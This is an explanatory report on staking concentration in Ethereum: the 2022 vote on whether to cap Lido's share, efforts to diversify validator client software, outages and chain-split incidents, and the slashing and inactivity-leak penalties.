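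### The case for capping Lido

In June 2022 Lido had more than 4 million ether, or 32% of all stake, and it had already briefly passed one-third. Lido is a liquid staking service, which gives customers a tradable token, stETH, for their locked ether. It hands the ether to professional operators, and at the time it had fewer than thirty. Holders of a second token, LDO, choose the operators.

Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, thought this last power was the main danger. In *The Risks of LSD* (2022), about liquid staking derivatives, Ryan argued that any such service becomes a basis for a cartel once it passes one-third, one-half or two-thirds of stake.

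Whoever proposes a block can earn extra by choosing and ordering its transactions, and more still by proposing several blocks in a row. An operator with 2% of validators gets two blocks in a row about three times a day. Operators with 32% between them, acting as one, would get about 740 such pairs a day. The argument is that LDO holders could therefore raise everyone's profits by telling the operators to cooperate, and could dismiss any that refused. Higher profits would attract more customers, which would strengthen the cartel. Governments that wanted certain transactions blocked would also have a convenient group of people to pressure.

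Ryan did not think replacing the LDO vote with an automatic rule would help. The rule would have to identify bad operators by comparing operators' earnings. Once a few operators had raised their earnings by abusive methods, honest ones would look like poor performers, and the rule would expel them.

Ryan also appealed to self-interest. If a staking cartel abused its power, Ethereum's users and developers could agree to destroy its stake, and Lido's customers would lose their money. Ryan therefore advised investors to avoid any service with more than 25% of the total stake, and the services to limit their own share.

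Vitalik Buterin suggested a gentler method than a hard cap, in which a service with more than 15% of stake would keep raising its fee until its share fell below that level. Large mining pools already tended to charge more and grow more slowly, and Buterin wanted large staking services to do the same on purpose. The Ethereum community would have to stop treating higher fees as greed.

Some supporters thought a temporary cap would be enough. One of them, Ryan Berckmans, argued in Lido's forum that Lido was dominant because it had few good competitors early on. He said a two-year limit would give others time to catch up, and Lido could lift it if an exchange began to take over.

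### The case against

Lido's founders created it to stop exchanges from winning the staking market, and its defenders expected a cap to benefit exchanges most. Exchanges such as Coinbase hold their customers' coins, run most of their own validators, and have shown that they give in to government pressure. Berckmans replied that Kraken's staking business was only a fifth of Lido's size and could not realistically catch up, because other competitors would be growing too. Izzy, a forum member, asked why anyone should give exchanges a chance to catch up.

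It was also doubtful that smaller services could take in the customers Lido turned away. Rocket Pool had room for about 2,500 more ether, or three days of Lido's new deposits, according to a summary Shapovalov added to the opening post of *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?* Rocket Pool operators had to put up 16 ether of their own for every validator, and not enough people wanted to. The service hoped to grow ten- or twentyfold after lowering that requirement. But DL News' *Rocket Pool debates token fix amid staking competition* later reported that a shortage of operators was still holding it back, so Lido's defenders seem to have been right on this point.

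The most basic disagreement was over whether Lido counted as one party. Its operators were separate companies in several countries, and none ran as much as 2% of Ethereum's stake. Vasiliy Shapovalov, a Lido developer, accepted that LDO holders might one day force the operators to act together, but wanted to solve this by limiting the holders' powers rather than Lido's size. Another defender pointed out that LDO holders could not yet threaten anyone, because Ethereum did not allow withdrawals and Lido could not take back ether it had already assigned. This was true in 2022, but the safeguard ended when withdrawals opened the next year.

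### A vote among the owners

From 24 June to 1 July 2022, LDO holders voted only on whether Lido should consider limiting itself. The Block's *Lido DAO begins voting on whether to limit its Ethereum staking dominance* (2022) reported that a second vote would settle the method if the answer was yes. The official count in *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?* was 80 million LDO against (99.81%) and 156,000 in favour. The organisers had told people who saw a problem but preferred another remedy to vote "no", so the votes against included some of theirs.

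Only LDO holders could vote, with one vote per token. The 100 largest wallets held about 95% of all LDO, and only 8% of the tokens were used to vote. People who had staked their ether with Lido could not vote unless they owned LDO, and the same was true of everyone else who relied on Ethereum, whom the cap was supposed to protect.

A cap might not have cost LDO holders much under Buterin's method, even though they control a treasury that receives part of Lido's fee. Lido took 10% of its customers' staking rewards, and by early 2024 half of that went to the treasury. If a higher fee cut Lido's share in half, the treasury would break even once it received 10% of rewards instead of 5%, for a total fee of 15%. If customers put up with more than that before they left, LDO holders would profit from the cap. Customers might well have done so, since Coinbase, as Eridian pointed out, charged 25% and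 its share held steady. LDO holders mainly stood to lose future growth, at a time when many people expected one service to end up with most of the market.

The result is therefore good evidence of what owners will vote for when growth is at stake, but it is little help in judging whether a cap was a good idea.

### How Lido's share fell anyway

Lido's share of staked ether fell from 32.5% in May 2022 to 20.7% in June 2026, according to Four Pillars, a research firm. The amount of ether staked through Lido roughly doubled over the same period. The table adds two points in between, from Eridian and from CryptoSlate's *Lido faces three-year low in Ethereum staking market amid stETH depeg turmoil*. Dividing Lido's ether by its share gives a rough total for all staked ether.

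| Date | Lido's share | Ether staked through Lido | All staked ether (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 32.5% | 4.1 million | 12.6 million |
| Early 2024 | about 32% | 9.2 million | 29 million |
| July 2025 | 25% | over 9 million | 36 million |
| June 2026 | 20.7% | 8.6 million | 41.5 million |

Almost all of the fall in Lido's share came after early 2024. Until then Lido had attracted about a third of new stake, just enough to keep its share level. Over the next two and a half years, total stake grew by about 13 million ether, while the amount staked through Lido fell by 0.6 million. Four Pillars attributes the fall in share to growth elsewhere, not to ether leaving Lido. That is right for the four years as a whole, but the small net outflow since early 2024 accounts for about two of the eleven percentage points Lido lost in that time.

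This timing is evidence against the theory that community pressure caused the fall. Alarm was loudest in mid-2022 and again in autumn 2023, but Lido's share barely moved either time. Pressure may still have limited Lido's growth, since its share stayed just under one-third for nearly two years, when many people had expected it to pass one-half. Eridian, who received a grant from Lido, thought that either competition or pressure could explain this. Coinbase's share was steady over the same months without a comparable campaign against it, which makes ordinary competition a bit more likely as the explanation.

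Customers did not leave Lido in large numbers when Ethereum began allowing withdrawals in spring 2023. A rush came only in July 2025, when customers were waiting to withdraw a record 235,000 stETH, under 3% of Lido's total. Many had been borrowing ether against their stETH to stake more, which became unprofitable when borrowing costs jumped. The large holders reported to be leaving included the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun and the investment firm Abraxas Capital. None of the reported causes concerned Lido's size.

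Four Pillars attributes most of the decline in Lido's share to institutions. From 2025, investment funds and companies with large holdings of ether began to stake it directly or through specialist providers, because they wanted to keep their assets separate and satisfy regulators. This fits the drop from 25% to 20.7% well, but it fits the earlier drop from 32% to 25% less well, since much of that probably happened before many institutions were staking. Restaking, which uses already staked ether to back other systems for extra income at extra risk, may explain some of the earlier drop. Will Shannon, who is in charge of Lido's arrangements with operators, said in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that restaking had drawn people towards riskier strategies. How much stake Lido lost this way is unclear.

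Total stake has kept growing, reaching a record 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026. If Lido still has about 8.6 million, its share is now just under 20%. Its share has stayed below one-third for well over a year, but it fell below 22% too recently to tell whether that will last. Shannon attributes slow demand for Lido's new institutional product to a long queue for new validators, which Four Pillars put at more than 50 days in June. Lido could therefore regain some share when the queue shortens.

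### Where the stake went

Lido's defenders had predicted that exchanges would take whatever Lido gave up. Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together had about 27% of stake in 2022, by Valdorff's figures, and about 30% in June 2026, by Sandmark's. That rise is only a quarter of what Lido lost, and it may not be real, because estimates of Coinbase's share alone have differed by more than three points. But this doesn't prove the defenders wrong, because a cap in 2022 would have turned customers away when exchanges were the obvious alternative, before institutions were staking on this scale.

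The most striking newcomer is BitMine, a listed company that buys and holds ether. In November 2026 it owned 4.9% of all ether and had staked most of it (Jones, *Bitmine’s ETH Treasury Hits 4.9% of Supply Amid Staking Risks*, 2026). Only about 36% of all ether is staked (EconoTimes, *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading*, 2026), so BitMine has somewhere between 7% and 13.5% of stake, depending on how much of its ether it has staked. BitMine has indicated that it will stop buying at 5%, apparently meaning 5% of all ether. If so, that is a self-limit of a sort, but it would still leave one company with up to 14% of stake.

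Whether Ethereum is better off depends on whether Lido counts as one party or many. The table shows how much Lido and BitMine add to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index under each view. It assumes that BitMine has staked all its ether and that Lido's professional operators are the same size.

| How to count Lido | 2022: Lido | 2026: Lido and BitMine |
|---|---|---|
| As one party | about 1,060 | about 610 |
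| As separate operators | about 40 | about 190 |

If Lido counts as one party, its decline has made staking much less concentrated, even with BitMine's arrival. If its operators are truly independent, concentration has risen, because stake has moved from dozens of small companies to one big owner. Counting Lido as one party seems more accurate now that withdrawals exist, because LDO holders can take ether away from an operator that displeases them. But the operators are still separate companies with their own staff and machines, so the improvement is probably smaller than the fall in Lido's share suggests. Measuring concentration in the AI market would presumably raise the same difficulty, because many companies may run or resell a model that one developer controls.

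The worry about Lido has faded in any case. Francis (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation Deposits $7.86M ETH Into Lido* that by July 2026 even the Ethereum Foundation, where Ryan worked when arguing for a cap, had put 4,938 ether into Lido.

### What Lido changed instead

After refusing to limit its size, Lido tried to make its size less dangerous, starting by adding operators. Blockworks' *Did Lido fly too close to the sun?* reported that it had 37 by October 2023, each with less than 1.5% of all stake. By June 2026 it had about 700, but 34 professional operators still ran 88% of Lido's stake. Those 34 each ran about half a percent of Ethereum's total stake on average, well within the 1% goal Lido had set in 2022.

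Most of the newcomers joined through programmes such as the Community Staking Module, which anyone can enter by putting up a deposit. LDO holders opened it to everyone by 58.1 million votes to 86, according to *Snapshot vote ended*. They also capped the module's share of Lido's stake, which limited Lido's smallest operators rather than Lido itself. One Lido governance proposal was to raise this cap from 2% to 3%, provided that certain existing operators received enough ether first. The cap has evidently risen since, as the module had 8.5% of Lido's stake by June 2026. Shannon expected it to have about 15% within a year.

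The institutional product, launched in January 2026, has a feature closer to Buterin's idea. Customers choose their own operators, and the more ether one operator collects, the less stETH a customer can obtain against it. This gives large customers a reason to spread their ether across several operators. However, the rule applies only to operators within Lido, not to Lido as a whole.

The biggest reform gave stakers some power over LDO holders. Lido developers proposed it during the 2022 debate, and LDO holders approved it three years later in a nearly unanimous vote that barely met the required turnout (The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025)). Stakers who object to a decision can lock their stETH in a special account. According to Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*, this triggers an adjustable delay and can end in a veto. People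 who are already withdrawing can add their claims to the protest, which, according to Lido's guide, helps delay the decision until they have withdrawn their ether.

The veto makes it much harder for LDO holders to rob or endanger Lido's customers. Ryan had argued in 2022 that it would do less to protect everyone else. Stakers are a small part of Ethereum's users, and they might be happy with a decision to block certain transactions if it kept regulators away or raised their income. They might also not react to a series of changes that were each too small to protest. Sam Kozin, a developer who helped design the veto, said at the time that it should apply only to decisions that could harm stakers (The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2*).

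## Getting Ethereum operators to run different software

Lido's 34 professional operators are separate companies, but a bug in a program they all use could stop them all at once. Since 2020, Ethereum's developers and volunteers have urged operators to use a variety of these programs, called clients. They helped end the dominance of the consensus client Prysm in 2022 and the execution client Geth in 2024. But by the end of 2025, another consensus client, Lighthouse, had grown well past the one-third share that campaigners consider safe.

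The early appeals followed an accident in August 2020 on a test network called Medalla. A fault in the Prysm client's clock took so many validators offline that the network could no longer finalize. In the confusion, between 3,500 and 5,000 validators cast votes that got them slashed, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Why client diversity matters* (2020). Many of their operators had turned off the safeguard against contradictory votes. The Foundation urged people, in capital letters, to try a new client.

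A dominant client's share determines how long developers have to deal with a serious bug. In *Client diversity on Ethereum's consensus layer*, Cook (2022) explains that if a client with more than two-thirds of validators accepts a bad block, its developers have about 13 minutes to find the bug, fix it and reach the affected operators before the false chain becomes final. If the client has half, neither side of the split can finalize at first, and developers have three or four weeks. Edgington (2026) points out in *Part 2* of an online book about Ethereum that reducing a client's share to just below two-thirds does not help much, because the inactivity leak would soon push it back above two-thirds on the client's own chain.

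### The campaigners' tools

Campaigners can't pay people to switch, so they rely mostly on publicity and practical help. Their main dashboard shows each client's estimated share next to a goal of under 33% and a danger line at 66%. It also offers guides for switching clients, which are useful because a careless switch can cost an operator money. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* mention three validators that lost stake to slashing in May 2023, probably because their operators made a mistake while changing clients or setting up a backup.

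Other lists name the companies that depend on a dominant client. In January 2024, for example, the news site Unchained listed staking pools and platforms that probably ran only Geth.

Client software is free, so the teams that write it need outside money. The main dashboard links to a donation page for most teams, and a fund called Protocol Guild divides donations among people who work on Ethereum's core software, including client developers. These donations help small teams survive but aren't aimed specifically at them, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on client shares. The Ethereum Foundation supported minority clients more directly in February 2026, when it began staking its own ether with a preference for them (crypto.jobs, *Ethereum Foundation Begins Staking ETH With Focus on Client Diversity*, 2026). The direct effect is tiny because the Foundation aimed to stake only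 70,000 ether (stakefish, *The State of Ethereum in 2026*, 2026), about 0.2% of all staked ether.

Some operators run several clients at once. Programs called Vouch and Vero can query each client for its view of the chain and vote only when enough of them agree, such as two out of three. A bug in one client then can't cause a wrong vote or take the validator offline. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* (2026) describes RockLogic, a Lido operator that runs five execution clients and six consensus clients.

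Another method, distributed validator technology, divides one validator's work among several machines. The machines can run different clients, but often don't. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) examined 5,000 recent slots from such validators, using requests to a relay run by Flashbots, where Data Always is a researcher. A relay passes ready-made blocks from specialist builders to validators, and the requests it receives usually identify the consensus client that sent them. Among the slots for which the relay received a request, 38% involved only one consensus client, and in two-thirds of those it was Prysm.

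Running less common software also has drawbacks. In November 2025, when Ethereum raised the amount of computation allowed in each block, two minority consensus clients, Teku and Nimbus, could not keep up on machines run by the operator Blockscape. For a week, 1,000 of its validators had trouble proposing blocks. Developers of the execution client Besu ran five consensus clients on a test network and found that maintaining five configurations took a lot of time whenever something went wrong.

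### Prysm

The early appeals did not stop Prysm from growing. In April 2021 a bug prevented Prysm validators from proposing blocks, and some stretches of 32 slots produced only seven blocks. Sproul, a Lighthouse developer and so not a neutral party, used the incident in *Why You Should Switch to Lighthouse* to ask operators to move. CoinDesk (2021) reported that by September Prysm had nearly two-thirds of the network and developers were again urging validators to switch. By Edgington's figures, Prysm had 68.1% of validators on 12 January 2022.

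Campaigners then concentrated on the biggest operators. Coinbase had 48,000 validators and Kraken had 30,000, and both ran more than 90% of them on Prysm, according to the Spanish-language site CriptoNoticias. Ethereum had fewer than 400,000 validators at the time, so these two companies accounted for at least 18 points of Prysm's 68% share. If they alone had left Prysm, its share would have dropped to about half, a bigger change than thousands of people staking from home could have made.

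AMBCrypto reported that Kraken told Superphiz, the organiser who also campaigned for the 22% cap, that it was looking at other clients but would not abandon Prysm completely. Coinbase had not yet commented, but it added other consensus clients at around this time. Prysm's share was about 33% in May 2023, according to its developers, and 39% in February 2024, according to Coinbase (2024). The two figures may come from different methods, so the rise may not be real. Either way, Prysm had lost more than 25 percentage points and did not regain them.

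The campaign probably caused much of this. Coinbase later said it had diversified "to help rebalance the network", which was what campaigners had asked for. Geth was even more dominant than Prysm in early 2022, but most of the campaigning then was about consensus clients, and Geth still had 84% two years later. The comparison is imperfect because large operators had fewer good alternatives to Geth. Coinbase said Geth had been the only execution client that met its technical requirements.

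### Geth

People turned against Geth after two of its competitors failed, first Besu and then Nethermind. On 21 January 2024, several versions of Nethermind began rejecting valid blocks. The bug affected about 8% of validators, and the Nethermind team fixed it within four hours, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. The chain kept finalizing during the outage, and Figment's *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue* put participation, the share of validators voting on time, at around 90%.

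After the Nethermind bug, people asked what would have happened if the same bug had been in Geth, and well-known crypto figures called on companies to stop using Geth. Two days later, Nethermind's share had risen despite the bug, from about 8% to 14%, Cointelegraph (2024) reported. Nethermind's developers had still not explained the bug in mid-March, according to the log in EthStaker's *Nethermind validators offline* (2024).

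Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug* reported that 6% of node operators had changed their execution client within a week. Two large staking companies, Allnodes and P2P, moved to Besu. Coinbase promised to use more than one client, and in late February it announced that about half of its validators would move to Nethermind. Geth's share was then 74%, according to Fathi's *Coinbase supports Nethermind and Erigon to ease Geth dependency*. Coinbase finished the move in March, and DL News' *Ethereum nears critical fix with Coinbase move* reported an estimate that Geth's share was just under two-thirds.

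| Date | Geth | Nethermind | Besu | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 84% | 8% | – | Blockworks |
| February 2024 | 74% | 13% | 9% | Fathi |
| March 2024 | just under 67% | – | – | DL News |
| October 2025 | 41% | 38% | 16% | *Client diversity* |

Estimates of Coinbase's share of stake in 2022 and 2023 ranged from about 9% to 13%. Moving half of its validators therefore cut Geth's share by 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points, about a quarter to a little over a third of Geth's total drop from January to March. Allnodes had 23,895 of Ethereum's roughly 979,000 validators, or another 2.4 points. This suggests that a few large buyers could shift market share among AI developers just as quickly if they had acceptable alternatives.

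Public pressure seems to have determined when Geth's share fell. Geth had been dominant for years, and several large companies moved within weeks of being criticised for using it. But Coinbase gave technical grounds for its decision, saying the other clients had improved a great deal since it last examined them and two now met its standards. The campaign might have achieved little if it had come before the other clients were ready. It also worked only on companies that cared about their standing with Ethereum users. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, would not say which clients it used.

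The long decline from two-thirds to 41% is harder to explain because there was no similar burst of switching. Some operators continued changes they had begun in early 2024. Coinbase, for example, planned to add a third client, Erigon, later that year.

New clients take a long time to benefit from these efforts. Coinbase won't adopt a client without "a sustained history of success", and LambdaClass, which makes the execution client ethrex, complained that "a production record is the one thing a client team can't grant itself". In July 2026, after six months of use on the main network, ethrex was running at three staking operators and barely showed up on the dashboards. One of the three, Stakely, tries minority clients on a test network with more than 15,000 validators before it stakes real ether with them.

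### Why the dashboards disagree

Validators don't have to disclose which client they run, so every published figure for a client's share is an estimate. *Data Methodology*, which explains the main dashboard's sources, describes several ways to estimate these shares.

The best-known figures for consensus clients came from blockprint, a program written by Sproul. Each client assembles blocks differently, and blockprint was trained to identify the client from those differences. Because validators propose blocks in proportion to their stake, this method automatically weighted large operators correctly. However, it sometimes confused the smaller clients with one another, and it was discontinued in 2025.

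Miga Labs, a research group, instead uses a program that queries each node on the network for the software it runs. This method counts a home staker's node with one validator the same as an exchange's node with thousands, so the results can be a fair measure of how many computers run each kind of software but a poor measure of how many votes depend on it.

For execution clients, the main source is a survey by a developer called Sonic, who asks staking companies what they use and weights each answer by the company's number of validators. The answers cover only 59.4% of the network. Sonic assumes that some of the rest run Geth and that the remainder split 40% Geth, 40% Nethermind and 20% others. If the October 2025 figures rest on those assumptions, about 16 points of Geth's 41 and 16 of Nethermind's 38 are guesses. Geth's real share could have been as low as about 25%, if no operator outside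 the survey used it, or as high as about 65%, if all of them did. Even 65% is just short of a supermajority, so the campaign had probably removed the worst danger. That conclusion depends on the companies having told the truth, which outsiders can't easily check, as 0xjorgeth, M25Marek and colleagues point out.

Network trouble on 4 December 2025 provided a small independent test of which execution clients validators use. Most validators get finished blocks from builders, which hides their client, but that day many had to build their own, and clients normally stamp their name on such blocks. Data Always (2025), in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, counted 377 of these blocks, of which 46% came from Geth and 31% from Nethermind. With so few blocks, luck could move Geth's figure by five points in either direction, so the result is compatible with 41%. But Geth's lead over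 Nethermind is too large to be luck, whereas the survey by then suggested that Nethermind might have overtaken it. The sample underrepresents Prysm users, because Prysm caused the trouble and most of its users couldn't build blocks at all.

### Lighthouse takes Prysm's place

While attention was on Geth, consensus clients became more concentrated again. By Data Always's count at the Flashbots relay, Lighthouse was the only consensus client used in 26% of slots in the first week of January 2025 and in 39% by the second week of December. Over the same period, Prysm's figure fell by about as much, from 28% to about 15%.

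These percentages include slots for which the relay received no request and so has no data. Excluding those slots raises Lighthouse's share to about 30% in January and 45% in December. With or without them, its share rose from below one-third to above it in less than a year.

Its share looks different again by other methods. In mid-December 2025, all of these figures for Lighthouse were in circulation or easy to derive:

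| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 39% | slots served by Lighthouse alone, out of all slots |
| 45% | the same, out of slots the relay could see |
| 56% | nodes running Lighthouse, however many validators each has |
| 69% | slots in which Lighthouse may have been one of several clients |

The 69% figure is an upper limit, because Vouch hides which clients it uses and Data Always counted every Vouch validator as a possible Lighthouse user. The 45% figure is the most useful for judging the danger because it excludes validators that also run other clients, which may survive a Lighthouse bug. At 45%, a Lighthouse failure could stop finality but could not immediately finalize a false chain.

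Nobody has shown why operators moved to Lighthouse, but its record gives them a good reason. Dapplion wrote in *Lighthouse Update #43* (2026) that Lighthouse had gone through three major upgrades in three years without an incident on the main network. An operator who wants to avoid outages would sensibly choose it, but the network becomes more fragile as more operators do so. In early 2026, the 13-person team that maintains Lighthouse had to issue three mandatory releases in four weeks to fix security problems in networking code it relies on.

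Reliable figures for late 2026 are scarce. Sigma Prime, which develops Lighthouse, says on an undated web page, *Lighthouse*, that more than half of the network runs it. stakefish, a staking company, put Lighthouse's share at 43% in 2026, but its consensus figures match those on the Ethereum website from October 2025 and are probably not a new measurement. It also put Geth at about 50% and Nethermind at 25%, which would mean that some of the progress on execution clients had been lost too, but could equally reflect a difference in method. Most of the survey data behind the main dashboard's execution figures had gone more than a year without an update, and Coinbase's dated from early 2025.

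The campaigns reduced Prysm's and Geth's shares for well over a year, but they did not keep the consensus clients balanced. Each campaign targeted whichever client was dominant and then faded. In December 2025, readers of the Flashbots figures were calling for a new one about Lighthouse.

### The day Prysm failed

On 4 December 2025, a few hours after an Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka, nearly all Prysm nodes stopped working properly. They had received votes from nodes that were out of sync with the rest of the network. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the chain, which takes a lot of computing power. Some nodes tried to do this more than 700 times at once and had no computing power left for their normal work.

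According to a detailed account by Prysm's developers, validators missed 248 of 1,344 slots (18.5%) over about four and a half hours. Participation fell to 75%, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards for votes. The developers heard about the trouble at 3:30 a.m. UTC and about an hour later told users to restart with a setting already in the current version. By 7:12 a.m., participation was back above 95%.

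Finality needs two-thirds participation, so at 75% the chain kept finalizing and few users probably noticed. Prysm's share had already fallen from the 39% it held in February 2024. At that share, a failure of all its nodes would have cut participation from the usual 97% or so to about 59%, and finality would have stopped. If all Lighthouse nodes failed when it had a 45% share, participation would fall to about 53%.

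The outage also gave an unusually direct measure of Prysm's share of validators. Participation dropped by 20 to 22 percentage points when nearly every Prysm node failed, so Prysm had a little over a fifth. The Ethereum website had listed its share as 31% in October, but that figure was credited to blockprint, which had shut down earlier in the year, so it was probably out of date.

Few operators changed clients afterwards. Data Always found no meaningful increase in the use of Lighthouse over the next two weeks. Prysm users had little reason to leave, since a restart fixed the problem and they lost less than 0.002 ether for every 32 staked. It was fortunate that they stayed, because many would presumably have gone to Lighthouse. An even milder outage in January 2024 had set off a wave of switching, so the damage can't explain the difference. Operators seem to have switched in 2024 because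 campaigners used the outage to draw attention to a much larger client that had not failed.

### When different clients make the same mistake

The failure of December 2025 closely resembled one from May 2023, which was more serious because it affected two clients, Prysm and Teku. Both spent too much effort on outdated but valid votes, according to *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*. The chain stopped finalizing for about 25 minutes on 11 May and for about an hour the next day, when participation fell to 30.7%, the lowest on record. Prysm had only about a third of the network, so it could not have caused this alone.

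Lighthouse stayed up because it dropped the troublesome votes. Prysm's developers considered that the better choice that day, but argued that it would have been worse if the network had really split, since nodes need those votes to work out which chain has more support. Having clients that behave differently protected Ethereum here, but it may also have contributed to the problem. Lighthouse was among the clients that sent out the votes that overwhelmed Prysm, which it did when the execution client beside it stopped responding. A network with one client would avoid such clashes, but would have no other client to rely on if that one failed.

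An even clearer case came on Holesky, the test network where most validators followed an invalid chain. On 24 February 2025 developers activated an upgrade there called Pectra. It changed how Ethereum handles new validators' deposits, and each execution client needed the address of the contract that receives them. That address is different on every network, but the specification gave only the main network's, according to *Besu Postmortem On Holesky Chain Split*, a summary of the Besu team's findings. Besu defaulted to the main network's address, Geth had no address set for Holesky, and Nethermind was also wrong. Only Erigon and Reth, the two smallest of the five clients on the main network, had the right address.

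When somebody made a deposit, the three misconfigured clients accepted a block that the other two rejected. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that developers found the cause within an hour and quickly released a fix, but by then most of the network had voted for the bad chain. Only about 10% of stake was on the valid chain, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). Developers discussed slashing the misled validators all at once to speed up the recovery, but one objected that stakers on the main network would never accept this.

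Some of those affected were experts in client diversity. The makers of Lodestar, a minority consensus client, had paired all their Holesky validators with Geth, so all of them voted for the bad chain, as ChainSafe admits in its *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*. The Lighthouse team avoided this by promptly shutting down its validators, according to *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, a collection of the teams' own accounts.

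This particular error would not have happened on the main network, because the specification did give that address. But Geth, Nethermind and Besu together had 95% of the main network in October 2025, so another mistake common to all three would be disastrous. The Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index doesn't measure this risk, because it counts the three as separate clients. With the October shares, execution clients score about 3,400, less than half their score in January 2024. If the three are counted as one because they would fail together, the score is about 9,000.

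Running several clients at once would not necessarily have helped either. An operator who ran the three most popular clients and required two to agree would have voted for the bad block, and so would one who ran all five and required three. Only a stricter rule, such as four out of five, would have kept the validator from voting, but it would also have caused more missed votes whenever two clients were down for ordinary reasons.

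Separate teams therefore protect a network only when they make different mistakes, and the same is true of AI models from different companies. Ethereum's teams usually make different mistakes. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists about forty faults, mostly different, found in eleven clients around the December 2025 upgrade. The mistakes that clients share tend to come from outside the teams' own code, for example from an incomplete specification. Third-party libraries are another possible source, and after the testnet failures the Besu team began replacing some of those it relied on for critical tasks.

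Disagreement between clients can also expose an error before it does harm. Three days after the Holesky failure, somebody reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different answers to the same cryptographic calculation. Nethermind passed all three test cases in the report, and Geth passed one. The incident report, *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025), traced the problem to a bug in Geth and a misleading sentence in the specification. If everyone had run Geth, there would have been no second answer to compare with. Feist had similarly argued that chain splits, which some people cite as a reason to have only one client, serve as a warning. With one client, the bug would still be there and its effects would be just as painful to undo, but nobody would be warned.

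After Holesky, some developers suggested that all execution clients read their settings from a file in one common format. This would remove one kind of discrepancy, but if the teams also shared the file's contents, a wrong address would affect all five clients instead of three. The Besu team also recommended that clients stop when a setting is missing instead of using a default, and that they report their settings in a standard way so people can compare them. Comparing settings seems safer because it leaves the teams independent. On Holesky, it would have shown before the upgrade that Erigon's and Reth's settings differed from those of the other three clients.

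## Penalties and caps written into the rules

Campaigners for client diversity had to rely on persuasion, but Ethereum's rules have included penalties for shared failures since proof of stake began. Two of these penalties grow when many validators fail at the same time, so users of the most popular software have the most to lose. The penalties did not stop Geth from reaching 84% of validators. Developers have since proposed penalizing everyday shared failures as well as disasters. Two other blockchains have tried to set limits directly, Cardano on pool size and Monero on hardware advantages.

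### The correlation penalty

Ethereum slashes a validator for signing contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same slot. The validator loses a small part of its stake at once and a second part 18 days later. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Edgington's online book, gives the formula for the second part:

correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB/T)

Here B is the validator's stake, T is all staked ether, and S is the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. If 1% of all stake is slashed in that window, each offender loses 3% of their stake. If 10% is slashed, each loses 30%, and at one third they lose everything. Attackers must sacrifice at least one third of all stake to finalize two conflicting chains, so they would lose their whole stake. Developers raised the multiplier from 1 to 3 in two steps as they got used to running the system.

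The 2025 Pectra upgrade changed both parts, according to Ethereum's consensus specification, *Electra*. The immediate penalty fell from 1/32 of stake to 1/4,096, or from 1 ether to about 0.008 ether for a validator with 32 ether. This was probably because Pectra also allowed validators to hold up to 2,048 ether, and at the old rate a validator that large would have lost 64 ether for a single mistake.

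Pectra also stopped rounding the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ether. Under the old rule, a 32-ether validator paid no correlation penalty until just over 1% of all stake had been slashed. In the 1% example, the 3% loss comes to 0.96 ether, which the old rules rounded to zero and the new rules charge in full. Pectra therefore lowered the penalty for isolated mistakes and raised it for some shared ones.

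Ethereum has barely used this penalty. According to Kiln's *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum*, the largest slashing on the main network by mid-2025 had involved 75 validators, each of which would lose only about 0.006 ether to the correlation penalty under the current formula. Nearly every slashing so far seems to have happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to avoid outages. No popular client has yet had a bug that got large numbers of its users slashed on the main network.

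### The inactivity leak

Validators that merely fail to vote do not get slashed, but they lose stake quickly if too many are absent at once. The inactivity leak begins when the chain has gone more than four epochs without finalizing. An epoch is a stretch of 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. Each validator has a score that rises by 4 for every epoch it misses during a leak and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it votes correctly and on time. According to eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, the charge per epoch is

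score × B / (4 × 2²⁴).

After t missed epochs the score is 4t, so the charge is tB/2²⁴. The charge grows steadily, which means that the total grows with the square of time. Because each charge also shrinks the stake on which the next one is based, the stake left after t epochs is roughly

B(t) = B₀ × e^(−t²/2²⁵).

At 225 epochs a day, this gives the following losses.

| Time absent during a leak | Stake lost |
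|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.15% |
| 3 days | 1.3% |
| 7 days | 7% |
| 18 days | 39% |
| 40 days | 91% |

Ethereum started with a gentler constant, 2²⁶, which would have made each of these losses take twice as long. The Pectra upgrade did not change the leak. The next big upgrade, Glamsterdam, still had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

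A validator that votes at least 80% of the time keeps its score near zero, so people with unreliable connections lose little to the leak. Validators that stay online earn nothing for their votes during a leak, which reduces the incentive to knock rivals offline. The main network's first leak, on 12 May 2023, ended so quickly that an absent validator lost far less than a thousandth of an ether to it.

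### The warning about Geth

In January 2024 Lachlan Feeney, founder of the infrastructure company Labrys, warned that a critical bug in Geth could cost its users 90% of their stake in about 40 days. Users of a failed minority client would lose 0.4% over the same period, according to FXStreet's *Geth Ethereum network share falls 5%*.

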